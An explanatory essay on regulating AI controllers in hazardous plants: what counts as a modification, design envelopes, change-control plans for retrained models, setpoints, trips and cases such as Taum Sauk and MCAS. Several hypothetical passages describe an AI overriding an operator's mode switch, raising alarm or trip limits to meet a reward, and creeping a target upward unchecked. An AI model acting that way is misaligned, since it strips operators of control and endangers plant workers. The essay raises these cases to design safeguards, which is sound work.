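The digital supplement makes this a little less clear, but screening the AI in is still the better reading. The supplement lists a switch from manual to automatic operation among its examples of interface modifications, which reviewers may assess case by case, and the NRC has accepted that approach for interfaces in general. An owner could therefore argue that automation no longer screens in by default. However, the supplement says that it does not alter the general guide unless it explicitly notes this, and it contains no such note about automation.

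There are also practical reasons to do so. Ten thousand matches are less reassuring than they sound. If the true rate of disagreement were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a sample that size. At 1,440 adjustments a day, the AI would then disagree with the operators about

1,440 × 3/10,000 ≈ 0.43 times a day,

or once every two or three days. Even this assumes that the future resembles the log, and the log may contain few cases of a failed sensor or a sticking valve.

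A comparison of values would also miss how the AI changes the operators' work. Someone who adjusts a valve by hand has to watch the water level, and may notice that the valve is responding more slowly than last week. Once the AI does the adjusting, the operator has less reason to watch and gets less practice. If the AI then fails, the operator may take longer to respond than the safety report assumes.

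A change that screens in needs a written evaluation, but it does not necessarily need NRC approval. The evaluation might find that the existing accident analyses already cover the worst the AI could do to the valves, that operators can still take over in time, and that accidents are no more likely. The plant could then approve the handover itself and keep the evaluation on file. Because the handover is the modification, it needs review only once. The AI's 1,440 routine adjustments a day would use the plant as approved and would not need separate reviews.

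The result might differ if the AI only recommended a value and an operator decided whether to enter it. The method of control would then be much closer to the old one, although reviewers would still need to assess the new display and whether operators were likely to accept the AI's recommendations without checking them. If a manual task had no connection with a design function, as with adjusting the heating in an office building, this part of the rule would not prevent automating it.

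### Regulations that assume a human

NRC documents are often written as if a person will carry out a task, without stating that a person must. The NRC began to examine its regulations and guidance for AI in June 2023. The Southwest Research Institute, a research contractor, carried out the analysis, and the NRC published the report in October 2024.

According to NEI Magazine, a trade publication unconnected with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the analysis found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. It sorted the gaps into eight categories. The first, "implied manual actions", covers statements that implicitly refer to an operator or technician performing a task. An AI that did the task without human involvement could conflict with such a statement, even if its writer had never considered that possibility. The largest category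 is similar and covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting.

The regulations themselves are less of an obstacle. The magazine reports that most requirements specify only that an action be completed, without assigning it to a human. This gives plants some room to automate, but it does not exempt them from 10 CFR 50.59. Even where a regulation does not specify who closes a valve, a particular plant's safety report may specify that an operator closes it within ten minutes. Giving that job to an AI would change the method described in the report.

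The analysis also left open whether AI systems should have switches that return control to operators in special circumstances, and whether operators should keep training on tasks they no longer perform. Both questions matter for the feedwater example because the evaluation there depends on an operator being able to take over.

The institute recommended new general guides on issues that affect many documents. In a set of NRC slides, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) reported that the agency's working group preferred writing new guidance to issuing a new regulation or revising the existing guides one by one. The group proposed starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring. It also observed that without guidance, applicants and evaluators struggle to judge whether an application is complete, and that early meetings between them had helped.

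## Ranges approved in advance, for the process and for the AI model

A single review can cover all of the feedwater AI's later adjustments. Engineers study a range of values once and record its boundaries, and later changes within that range don't need a new review. Several industries do this with temperatures, machine speeds and spare parts. Medical-device regulators have begun to do something similar with AI models, which is harder because a retrained model doesn't lie on a scale between two tested models.

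### Design envelopes

In the 1993 edition of its configuration standard, now archived, the U.S. Department of Energy called such a range a design envelope. Design engineers decide in advance which substitute parts and adjustments are acceptable, and the maintenance crew can choose among them. The department's examples include torque values, machining tolerances and the number of heat exchanger tubes a crew may plug.

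Suppose a heat exchanger has 400 tubes, and the engineers have calculated that it still cools well enough with 20 of them plugged. A crew that finds the twelfth leak can plug it that afternoon. Plugging the twenty-first is the same job, but it is a design change, so it has to wait for an engineer. Any change without an approved range also has to wait. A controller needs the same default, because software can easily treat a missing limit as no limit.

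The current standard applies the idea to settings. In one example, a pump starts at 60 pounds per square inch and the acceptable range is 55 to 65. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, moving the setting to 62.5 generally needs no new design analysis, while moving it outside the range does. The department still calls the move to 62.5 a change, so the site has to record it.

### Design space and established conditions

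Drug manufacturing has the clearest version of the idea. Guideline Q8 from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, uses the term "design space" for a combination of material properties and process settings that the manufacturer has shown to give a product of the right quality. The manufacturer proposes the design space and the regulator assesses it. EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, says, "Working within the approved design space is not considered as a change." Moving out of it is a change and normally starts a regulatory procedure.

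ICH gives an example in the annexes to a later guideline, Q12. A manufacturer blends powders in a V-shaped drum. In the simplest version it registers one speed, 20 revolutions a minute, and one time, 20 minutes, and has to notify the regulator to change either. In a second version it registers a design space of 10 to 20 revolutions a minute and 15 to 25 minutes, and can use any pair of values inside it. The slowest and shortest blend turns the drum

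10 × 15 = 150 times, and the fastest and longest 20 × 25 = 500 times.

The manufacturer therefore needs evidence that 150 turns mix the powders properly and that 500 do no harm. Registering a single speed and time would have required much less evidence.

Q12 also introduces "established conditions". RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes these as the legally binding information needed to assure product quality. Any change to one requires a submission to the regulator, and the type of submission depends on the risk. In the blending example, a different mixing principle needs approval in advance. A new particle-size limit needs only a notification, though widening the limit requires a more demanding notification than tightening it. According to the copy of the annex published by PMDA, Japan's medicines regulator, better knowledge of a process can make the established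 conditions less extensive and the reporting more flexible.

That arrangement seems fair for AI controllers too. A site that wants a wide range should do the analysis to support it, and can use a narrow range until then.

However, a design space concerns product quality, not whether the vessel will burst. A plant that makes a drug by a hazardous reaction also needs safe operating limits, and its controller has to keep the process within both.

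### Two acceptable values can make an unacceptable pair

Drug regulators also accept ranges for single settings. But if the acceptable range for one setting depends on the value of another, both settings belong in a design space, according to the summary *EMA´s Questions and Answers relating to Flexibility in Manufacturing Conditions*.

The invented reactor shows why. Suppose its AI may set the catalyst dose as well as the temperature. The approved temperatures are still 75 to 85 °C, and the approved doses are 0.8 to 1.2 times the standard one. Assume that the heat released is proportional to the dose and, as before, doubles for every 10 °C. Assume also that at 80 °C the cooling system can remove 1.5 times the heat that the standard dose produces, and that this capacity grows in proportion to the difference between the reactor and its 20 °C jacket water. The share of the cooling in use at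 temperature T is then

dose × 2^((T − 80)/10) ÷ (1.5 × (T − 20)/60).

The engineers want this share to stay at or below 90%, so that some cooling remains if a pump weakens.

| Temperature | Catalyst dose | Heat released | Cooling available | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 67% |
| 85 °C | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 87% |
| 80 °C | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 80% |
| 82 °C | 1.2 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 89% |
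| 85 °C | 1.2 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 104% |

Either setting can go to its maximum on its own. If both do, the reaction releases more heat than the cooling can remove with the valve wide open. The temperature rises, the reaction speeds up, and the plant then depends on its alarm and trip. A controller that compares each value only with its own range would not detect the problem.

The site can give the controller the formula, so that it checks temperature and dose together. Or the site can approve a smaller box, such as 75 to 82 °C with any dose up to 1.2. Every pair in that box passes, and an operator can remember the limits. But the plant gives up 83 to 85 °C at the standard dose, which is safe and may give the best yield. The formula also gets harder to establish as the number of settings grows. A box with ten adjustable settings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and the worst combination may not be at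 a corner.

### When the model changes and the plant does not

Suppose the AI can change only these two settings, and a separate program blocks any pair of values outside the approved region. An engineer retrains the AI overnight, and in the morning every setting on the plant is unchanged. Has the engineer modified the plant?

Retraining the model is an engineering modification under the definition used here, because it replaces the numbers that determine what the approved software does. The owner could reply that this is a technicality, since the safety engineers approved the whole region and any model that stays inside it is acceptable, much as a site needs no review when a different qualified operator comes on shift.

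The owner would be right if the analysis covered every way of moving around inside the region, but it may not. Imagine that the new model switches the target between 79 and 81 °C once a minute. Both values are well inside the range. The cooling valve, though, now reverses 1,440 times a day. If the valve is good for 100,000 reversals and the old model caused ten a day, it would have lasted about 27 years. It will now last

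100,000 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 69 days.

The site should probably limit how often the target may move. But no human operator would have moved it so often, so nobody may have thought of the limit until a valve failed. The old model at least had a record of not moving the target this often.

It is therefore safer to treat a change to the model as a modification unless someone has already reviewed changes of that kind. How much review it needs depends on what has changed.

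**Retraining** is the mildest case if the model keeps its structure, inputs and objective and only learns from newer data. It can still make the model worse if, for example, the new data come from a month when a sensor was reading low.

**A new model version** may differ from the old one in ways the supplier does not describe. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that vendors sometimes modify a part's firmware without changing its model number, so a replacement that looks identical may not be equivalent. The risk is greater when a site uses an AI model over a supplier's network, because the supplier can replace the model without any work at the plant. The contract should require the supplier to keep the version fixed.

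**A new objective** may require only a different number in a settings file. If the controller already weighs yield against the price of energy, and the engineers tested it over a range of prices, a new price within that range is routine. Adding production speed as a goal is a modification, because optimisers often settle at one of their permitted limits, and a new objective can change which one. A plant that engineers expected to reach 85 °C occasionally may then run at that temperature all year.

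**A new sensor input** is often an improvement, but the AI can now go wrong when that sensor fails. Reviewers need to know what the AI does with a missing or frozen reading, and whether anything else on the plant relies on the same instrument.

**A new tool**, such as access to a second valve or the ability to run its own code, is the clearest modification of the five. The engineers approved a region for the outputs the AI had at the time, so that region sets no limit on the new valve.

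Systems built on general-purpose language models have more parts that can change. On 18 August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that such a device could change through its underlying model, its prompts, its retrieval method, its guardrails or the logic connecting its steps. Someone who edits a prompt may well not think of it as a software change. The discussion paper also raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. The paper is not policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and comments are open until 19 October.

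### Plans for changing a medical AI

The FDA already has a way to approve planned changes to AI in medical devices in advance. In December 2022, Congress added a provision on "predetermined change control plans" to the law on devices. A manufacturer describes its intended changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

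The agency set out what a plan should contain in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends the same three parts:

- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the modifications
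- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommended a limited number of specific modifications, each linked to its own test. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the release of the update, and it sets the pass criteria in advance. The test data must not be used for training and should generally come from different sites.

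If the manufacturer follows the plan, it records the change in its own quality system and doesn't need a new application. If it makes a listed change without following the protocol, it will probably need one. Changing the plan generally needs the FDA's authorisation too, which stops a manufacturer from lowering a pass mark after a disappointing result.

The FDA's examples of suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population, accepting the same signal from another make of scanner, and adding a simple input such as the patient's age. The device must keep its intended use. By analogy, an industrial site could plan for retraining and for some new sensors. A new objective seems closer to a new intended use, and a new tool probably is too, so both would need their own review.

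Regulators elsewhere are moving in the same direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. It covers medical software in general and has much the same three parts. IMDRF also expects a plan to include a mechanism that stops any change that fails its pre-set criteria. The document is not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans.

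Inside a design space, a drug maker can move from 15 to 18 revolutions a minute without repeating the experiments that justified the range, but under these plans a device maker has to run the tests every time it retrains its model. If a blend works at 10 and at 20 revolutions a minute, and the engineers understand the mixing, they have good reason to expect it to work at 15. Good performance from two AI models isn't a similar reason to expect it from a third. The FDA approves a procedure for checking new models because it can't define a range of good models in advance.

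For the reactor, a plan might allow monthly retraining with the same inputs and objective. The protocol could require the new model to run through 3,000 simulated situations, including failed sensors and sticking valves, without one unacceptable action. A model that misbehaves in 1 situation in 1,000 would pass this test with a probability of

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That is reassuring for one attempt. But suppose the engineers respond to each failure by retraining with a different random starting point, and the new models are no better. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about

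1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or require an engineer to find out why a model failed before anyone trains another. It should also specify who can restore the previous model and how quickly.

A chemical plant could probably put such a plan through its management-of-change procedure as a single proposal, since OSHA leaves much of the procedure's design to the employer. Each retraining would still need a record showing that it followed the plan.

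### A controller that keeps learning

Some controllers adjust themselves as they run instead of being retrained monthly, so there is no fixed model to test. The FDA's 2024 guidance covers modifications that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning". The agency said it would consider plans for them, though it noted the extra complexity, and suggested that manufacturers set clear boundaries on the automatic updates.

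One argument for approving only the boundaries is that the safety analysis already allows for operators' mistakes and control failures. If that analysis holds for any sequence of settings inside the approved region, it does not matter which model chose them or whether the model has changed. The third version of ICH's blending example is a loose precedent, because the manufacturer relies on controlling the result of the blending and does not have to report changes to speed or time. Learning also has a safety benefit, because a controller that detects weakening cooling can move away from 85 °C months before the next scheduled retraining.

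The blending precedent is weaker than it looks. A manufacturer can measure a blend and discard it if it is bad, but a runaway reaction can't be discarded, so a reactor's boundaries have to work before the result is known. Engineers also have to anticipate behaviour like the one-minute switching that wore out the valve, and a model that keeps changing has more chances to do something they didn't foresee.

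The main argument for freezing the model is that a test result applies only to the version that was tested. If the controller updates itself every minute, each version would need to go through its 3,000 simulated situations before the next one replaces it a minute later. A fast simulator could perhaps manage that, but the 5% chance of passing a bad model would then arise up to 1,440 times a day. Operators also learn what a controller normally does and notice when it does something odd, which they can't do if its normal behavior keeps changing. After an incident, investigators need to know exactly which model was running, which is easy if the site changes it once a month.

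Learning can also make the controllers at similar plants differ. The FDA asks manufacturers to say whether a change will be the same on every device or will depend on local conditions. If the controllers at ten reactors each learn from their own reactor's data, they will soon differ, and a good record at one reactor will be only limited evidence about the other nine.

Freezing the model seems the better default for a hazardous process, but boundaries are still needed because a frozen model can be wrong. The site can keep most of the benefit of continuous learning by letting a second copy of the AI learn without any connection to the valves. Once a month, the site can put that copy through the planned tests and install it if it passes.

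Controllers that learn very little are a reasonable exception. Suppose the model is fixed except for one number, its estimate of how well the jacket transfers heat, and this number can move only between 60% and 100% of its value for a clean jacket. Engineers can examine the controller's behaviour across that range, just as they did for temperature. If the estimate reaches 60%, it stops there and the controller alerts an engineer, who will probably want to clean the jacket anyway.

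## Setpoints, tuning, trips and control logic

A plant's control system contains perhaps several thousand numbers, including the jacket estimate and the target temperature. The commands that change them look alike, but far more of the safety analysis depends on some than on others. The table starts with the most routine items and uses examples from the invented reactor.

| Item | What it does | What depends on it | Who normally changes it | When a change is a modification |
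|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Gives the target, 80 °C | Spare cooling, analysed from 75 to 85 °C | Operator or AI | Outside the approved range |
| Controller mode | Decides whether the loop, the AI or a person moves the valve | Whether anything responds to a disturbance | Operator | If the new mode becomes the normal way to run |
| Tuning constant | Sets how strongly the valve responds to an error | How far the temperature overshoots | Control engineer | Disputed |
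| Alarm limit | Alerts the operator at 90 °C | The operator's time to respond | Engineers, after review | Always, unless the site has approved a range |
| Setpoint limits | Reject targets outside 75 to 85 °C | The claim that the process stays in its analysed range | Control engineer, after review | Always |
| Trip value | Stops the reaction at 95 °C | The margin below the vessel's rating | Design authority | Always |
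| Bypass | Disables a trip or alarm | That layer's share of the risk calculation | Operators or maintenance staff, with written permission | Unless an approved procedure covers it |
| Control logic | Decides which conditions cause which actions | Every sequence and interlock in the program | Control engineer, after review | Always |
| Firmware | Runs the controller itself | Whether the program and its numbers still mean the same thing | Control engineer or supplier, after review | Always |

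The order is rough. For example, a new trip value on a reactor deserves more attention than new logic for the car-park lighting. Sites also divide the authority differently.

### Two meanings of "setpoint"

A site might write a rule that the AI "may change setpoints", probably meaning target temperatures. But a trip also has a setpoint, so the rule would let the AI change that too. Software can have the same problem. If the target's address is TC-101.SP and the trip value's address is TT-101.SP, a filter that permits every address ending in "SP" will permit both.

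The target and the trip also have different justifications. DOE's *Setpoint Changes* (1999), a training outline, expects trainees to determine the basis of an existing setpoint and judge whether an adjustment is appropriate. An 80 °C target may have been chosen because it gives a good yield, and 81 °C may do just as well. For a trip, engineers calculate backwards from the damage they want to prevent, and anyone who wants to move the trip has to redo the calculation. They start from the vessel's 120 °C rating and subtract the heating that continues after the trip acts, the possible sensor error and a safety margin.

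It is safer for the site's rule to name each address the AI may write to than to name a kind of number.

### Modes, alarms and limits on the setpoint

A basic controller usually has at least three modes. In manual, a person sets the valve position. In automatic, the controller holds the process at a target the operator entered. In the third, often called cascade or remote, the controller takes its target from another program, such as the AI.

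The AI should be able to hand control of a loop back to the operator, but only the operator should be able to return control to the AI. Operators change modes all the time, but an AI with the same permission could override them. If an operator who distrusts the AI switches the loop out of remote mode, the AI could switch it back. It could also select manual and move the valve itself, which would bypass the basic controller that the safety analysis assumes is working.

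ISHN's *Managing Process Changes*, an article in a safety trade magazine, gives a changed alarm set point as an example of something that needs management of change. The reactor shows why. By the cooling figures in the catalyst example, the reaction at the standard dose gives off more heat than the cooling can remove once the temperature passes about 88 °C. When the alarm sounds at 90 °C, the temperature is already rising by itself and cooling alone can't stop it, so the operator has to act, for example by stopping the catalyst feed. Raising the alarm to 92 °C removes two of the five degrees between the alarm and the trip, but it removes more than half of the operator's time to respond, because a runaway is slowest at the beginning.

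An AI rewarded for fewer alarms would favor this change. A tired operator would too, but would normally have to ask an engineer.

The limits on a setpoint exist only to restrict whoever enters targets, so they don't constrain an AI that can rewrite them. Changing a limit may seem harmless because raising the maximum from 85 to 88 °C does nothing to the plant until someone enters a higher target.

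### Is tuning a routine adjustment?

Most basic controllers use a rule called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the error between the measurement and the target, the controller's output is

K × [e + (1/Tᵢ) × ∫e dt + T_d × de/dt].

The first term responds to the present error. The second grows for as long as an error persists, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. Tuning means choosing K, Tᵢ and T_d. Olsen and Ito's *Implement an Effective Loop Tuning Strategy* explains that too much integral action can make a loop oscillate, and that derivative action in the wrong place can make it unstable.

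Control engineers have good reasons to treat retuning as part of their daily work. A plant may have hundreds of loops, and the process under them changes. According to Control Engineering's *The control system is key to optimal loop tuning*, a loop's tuning has to change when the process starts to respond differently. If scale builds up on the reactor's jacket, for example, the loop's behaviour will change even if its tuning constants stay the same. Engineers can also check a change before making it. Process Worldwide describes software that records a loop's signals and simulates its behaviour with new constants.

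The first reason for human review is the control loop's purpose. *PID Tuning Rules* states that a loop's most important requirement is to prevent a safety system or relief device from activating, and recommends judging the loop mainly by peak error, the furthest the process strays from its setpoint.

Suppose that a surge in the feed pushes the reactor 2 degrees above its target under the present tuning. An engineer makes the loop gentler to spare the cooling valve, and the same surge now pushes it up 5 degrees. With a target of 80 °C the peak is 85 °C, and nobody notices a problem. With a target of 84 °C, which the AI may choose without review, the peak is 89 °C, where the reaction outruns the cooling. If that happens four times a year, and the operator and the trip fail as often as in the first calculation, the reaction gets past both of them

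4 × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 0.004 times a year,

or once in 250 years. The original figure was once in about 11,000. The engineer has changed no limit, alarm or trip.

Both arguments seem right to me, but for different loops, and a test from the electricity grid helps to tell those loops apart. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires power companies to study certain changes to equipment connected to it. Its standard FAC-002 used to apply to facilities that someone was "materially modifying". That phrase caused confusion, partly because federal grid rules gave a similar phrase a different meaning, so version 4 uses "qualified change" instead. Each planning coordinator, the body that plans the grid in an area, must publish its own definition of a qualified change.

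The examples in NERC's *Implementation Guidance for FAC-002-4* (2022), a draft, depend largely on how the equipment will respond:

- For inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, a change in any control setting counts if it alters their support for frequency or voltage, or the point at which they stop supplying current.
- For governors and exciters, which control a generator's power and voltage, an unplanned change counts if it alters the response to grid disturbances and will probably last more than six months.
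- For power system stabilisers, which damp oscillations, setting changes count without any such condition.

These are only suggestions, and a coordinator may define the term differently. Some of the examples use simple thresholds, such as a 10% change in output, rather than response. But the inverter example fits tuning well, because it lets an engineer retune freely unless the change would noticeably affect the grid.

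Someone still has to predict how the plant will respond. *FAC-002-4 Interconnection Studies with an IBR Focus*, from Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, recommends modeling inverter-based plants in detail and comparing the models with measured performance.

A chemical site could adopt a similar rule. On the reactor, new tuning constants might be routine if a tested simulation shows that the temperature stays below 87 °C during the worst expected surge, starting from any target in the approved range. Constants that fail the test, or that nobody has simulated, would go to review. The AI could retune the loop using constants that engineers had checked in advance. For a loop that heats an office, the control engineer's judgement is enough.

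### Raising the trip by two degrees

An engineer proposes raising the reactor's trip temperature from 95 to 97 °C, perhaps because the trip has caused two needless shutdowns this year. This is a modification because it alters the safety system and would make the recorded upper safe operating limit of 95 °C wrong. The US version of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems, requires procedures to "initiate, document, review, implement and approve" any change to the system other than a replacement in kind (quoted in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*).

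Two degrees may still sound trivial when the vessel's rating is 25 degrees away. But with the cooling valve wide open, the rate at which the reactor heats itself is proportional to

2^((T − 80)/10) − 1.5 × (T − 20)/60,

which is about 0.95 at 95 °C and 1.32 at 97 °C. The reactor is therefore heating up 39% faster when the trip acts, and it continues to accelerate. Suppose that the shutdown takes a fixed time to work and that, starting from 95 °C, it stops the temperature at 107 °C. If one integrates the formula over the same length of time starting from 97 °C, the temperature reaches 120 °C. A real reaction slows as it uses up its ingredients, so this exaggerates the effect, but a reviewer would have to find out by how much.

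Lowering the trip to 93 °C would also be a modification, even though it sounds purely cautious. The operator would have less time between the alarm and the trip, and the plant would shut down and restart more often, which has its own hazards.

A bypass turns a trip off, usually so that a technician can test the sensor. OSHA's training handout lists running a process while certain safety systems are unavailable as a change to the safety system. On the invented figures, the trip fails one time in a hundred, so the accident rate is a hundred times higher while the bypass is on. One day of bypass a year adds

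1/365 ≈ 0.27%

to the 1% chance that the trip will not work when the plant needs it. That may be a fair price for a tested sensor. The same sum for a month gives about 8%.

Setting a trip at 500 °C in a process that never gets that hot has the same effect as bypassing it, but the change doesn't appear on the list of bypasses. An AI that can write trip values can therefore effectively disable a trip even if the site denies it the bypass command.

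### Logic, firmware and the key switch

Control logic runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. Many PLCs have a key switch on the front, typically with positions for run, program and remote. In the run position, the PLC executes its program and blocks edits. In the program position, it allows edits but stops controlling the process. In the remote position, an engineer can switch between those two modes over the network.

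A PLC's key switch physically separates operating a plant from modifying it, and no software can turn the key. The separation is crude, though, because it is between code and data. Operators' screens still have to send values to a PLC in run mode, so a trip value that the program treats as data may remain open to change. The switch also gives little protection if someone has left it in remote mode to avoid walking back to it.

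New firmware or a replacement control system can change the effect of a setting even when its value stays the same. Emerson's *Dodge DCS Migration Startup Surprises* warns that systems use different forms of the PID rule and different units, so one may record integral time in minutes and another in seconds. Copying the value 5 from the first to the second makes the integral action 60 times as strong, but a comparison of the two settings files would show no difference.

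### Taum Sauk: a trip above the top of the wall

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir. Early on 14 December 2005, automatic pumping overfilled the reservoir and the dam broke. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes and the water destroyed a park superintendent's house, but nobody died.

The *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by a team from FERC, the federal regulator of hydroelectric dams, describes the controls in detail. In normal operation, pressure sensors measured the water level and stopped the pumps. Two probes higher up, HIGH and HIGH-HIGH, were the trip, and would stop the pumps if the probes got wet.

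| Level | Elevation (feet) |
|---|---|
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,596.99 |
| Last pump's normal stop, late 2004 | 1,596.0 |
| Probes, November 2004 | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 |
| Probes, by 30 September 2005 | 1,597.4 and 1,597.66 |
| Last pump's normal stop, from 7 October 2005 | 1,594.0 |
| Pressure sensor reading at the breach | 1,593.72 |
| Estimated true level at the breach | about 1,597.7 |

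The normal stop and the first probe were initially set at the same height, so unwanted trips were likely. Staff could have stopped the pumps earlier, but they instead raised the probes until both were above the lowest part of the wall, which had settled over the decades. They also changed the code so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds to count, and both probes, rather than either one, had to be wet to cause a trip.

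Requiring both probes does reduce false trips. But suppose that each probe independently fails 1% of the time, like the two feedwater controllers. If either can stop the pumps, the trip fails only 1 time in 10,000. If both must respond, it fails when either probe does, with a probability of

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02,

or 1 in 50. FERC found no documents giving the technical reasons for either code change, and no formal procedure for testing changes. Comments in the code still put the probes at 1,596.5 and 1,596.7 feet, so software that relied on them would have had the wrong trip levels.

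Then the pipe that held the pressure sensors came loose, and the sensors began to read low. Staff noticed in October and lowered the normal stop by two feet. This was a cautious setpoint change, based on the error as they understood it. By the morning of the breach, the sensors were reading about four feet low.

The height of the probes probably mattered most. At their original heights, both would have been wet once the water reached 1,596.2 feet, and a 60-second delay with one pump running adds less than an inch to the water level. Even with the altered code, the last pump should then have stopped with the water more than half a foot below the lowest point of the wall. An independent panel, whose conclusions appear in slides from FERC (2020), also counted the probes' height among the primary root causes. The code still mattered after the overflow had begun. FERC calculated that letting HIGH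 alone stop the pumps after ten seconds would have kept at least 3.6 more inches of water from going over the wall.

Accounts differ on why Ameren moved the probes. Southeast Missourian's *Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure* reports an engineer's view that waves had often hit them and caused false alarms. According to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007), the Highway Patrol concluded that employees wanted to fill the reservoir higher and generate more electricity. Either way, a reviewer who asked for the height of the lowest wall panel would have found the problem.

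The case is good evidence that people can disable a trip through a series of small changes, each with a plausible purpose. It is weaker evidence about automation, because the program ran as written and people made every change. A rule about what software may write would not have stopped anyone from raising the probes by hand. The controls were also not the only cause. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Construction and controls played role in Taum Sauk reservoir collapse* reports that experts hired by the plant's owner also blamed the dam's poor design.

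### MCAS: from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which the anonymous commenter raised with the NRC, involved a limit on a controller's output. The aircraft's larger engines made the control column feel too light in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down in those conditions.

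According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft entered service with that version, and two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

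Boeing reviewed the change, and senior leaders approved it at a meeting. The company says it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the wider speed range many times. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that nobody had updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover it. AIN (2020) reports a similar finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general, who also found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change. An approval and a test flight were therefore not enough to keep the safety documents consistent with the design.

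The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS needed a larger angle there to do the same job. The roughly fourfold increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees therefore does not imply a fourfold increase in effect. The FAA also identified other faults: MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wing to the airflow, and it could activate repeatedly. The case does not show that 0.6 degrees would have been safe with those faults. Boeing made the change during development, not to a system already in service.

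The fault most relevant to an AI's permissions is that MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing had limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser each time, but it could reset and move it again. A controller limited to opening a valve 5% at a time can likewise open it fully in 20 moves. The revised software compares two sensors and allows one activation per event (FAA, 2022). It also disables MCAS if the stabiliser passes a reference position, so the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

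## Small, temporary and emergency changes

A position limit could stop the valve from being opened fully in 20 small moves. But small moves can also change a plant without exceeding any limit, as can a temporary repair or a practical solution to a situation that the procedures don't cover.

### Twenty moves of 0.2 °C

Suppose the invented reactor's AI raises the target temperature by 0.2 °C each week because the yield improves slightly each time. After twenty weeks the target is 84 °C, and the AI keeps it there. Each increase is smaller than the normal temperature fluctuation, and 84 °C is within the approved range of 75 to 85 °C, so all twenty are routine adjustments.

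Whether the engineers' analysis still fits the plant depends on how long they expected it to run that hot, and the range doesn't say. Imagine that they assumed 84 °C for a tenth of the year and 80 °C for the rest, and used this to estimate the life of a protective lining inside the vessel. The lining is 2 mm thick and loses 0.16 mm a year at 80 °C. If wear doubles for every 10 °C, as the reaction rate does, the lining should last

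2 ÷ (0.16 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 2^0.4)) ≈ 12.1 years,

so the site plans to replace it after ten. With the target at 84 °C all year, it lasts only

2 ÷ (0.16 × 2^0.4) ≈ 9.5 years.

The reaction mixture then reaches the steel about six months before the new lining arrives, and no alarm sounds in the meantime.

Accident rates can also depend on how long a change is in place. In the tuning example, the rate of one accident in 250 years assumed that the target was always 84 °C. If the target were 84 °C only a tenth of the time, the rate would be one in 2,500 years.

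*Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) is about small changes that add up to a significant one so gradually that nobody carries out a risk assessment. One example is the RAF Nimrod that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Fuel leaks on these aircraft had increased fourfold since 1983, to around 40 a year, but nobody had analysed the trend. The paper also warns about changes that sound harmless, such as lowering the pressure, which can reduce the flow and let material settle in the pipes. An optimiser might make this change to save energy.

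They describe creeping changes as unplanned, and unplanned changes partly cancel out. If the AI's twenty moves of 0.2 °C went up or down at random, the target would typically end up only about 0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.9 °C from where it started. An optimiser moves the target in whichever direction improves its objective, so the moves add up to the full 4 °C, and nothing in that objective brings the target back.

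### A pipe that wore out faster

Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had a real case of wear that outran its inspections. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate the industry. According to CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013), the oil entering one pipe got hotter, from 625 °F (329 °C) in 1992 to 680 °F (360 °C) in 2002. The refinery's crude oil also contained nearly 85% more sulphur in 2012 than in 1984. Hot sulphur compounds corrode carbon steel, and both changes speed this up. One section of the pipe lost about 33% of its wall in 26 years and another 57% in the next ten, so the yearly loss rose from

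33 ÷ 26 ≈ 1.3% to 57 ÷ 10 = 5.7%.

If the pipe wall had kept thinning at the old rate, more than half of it would have remained in August 2012. CSB's *Status Change Summary* describes how the pipe instead failed and the vapour engulfed 19 employees, all of whom survived.

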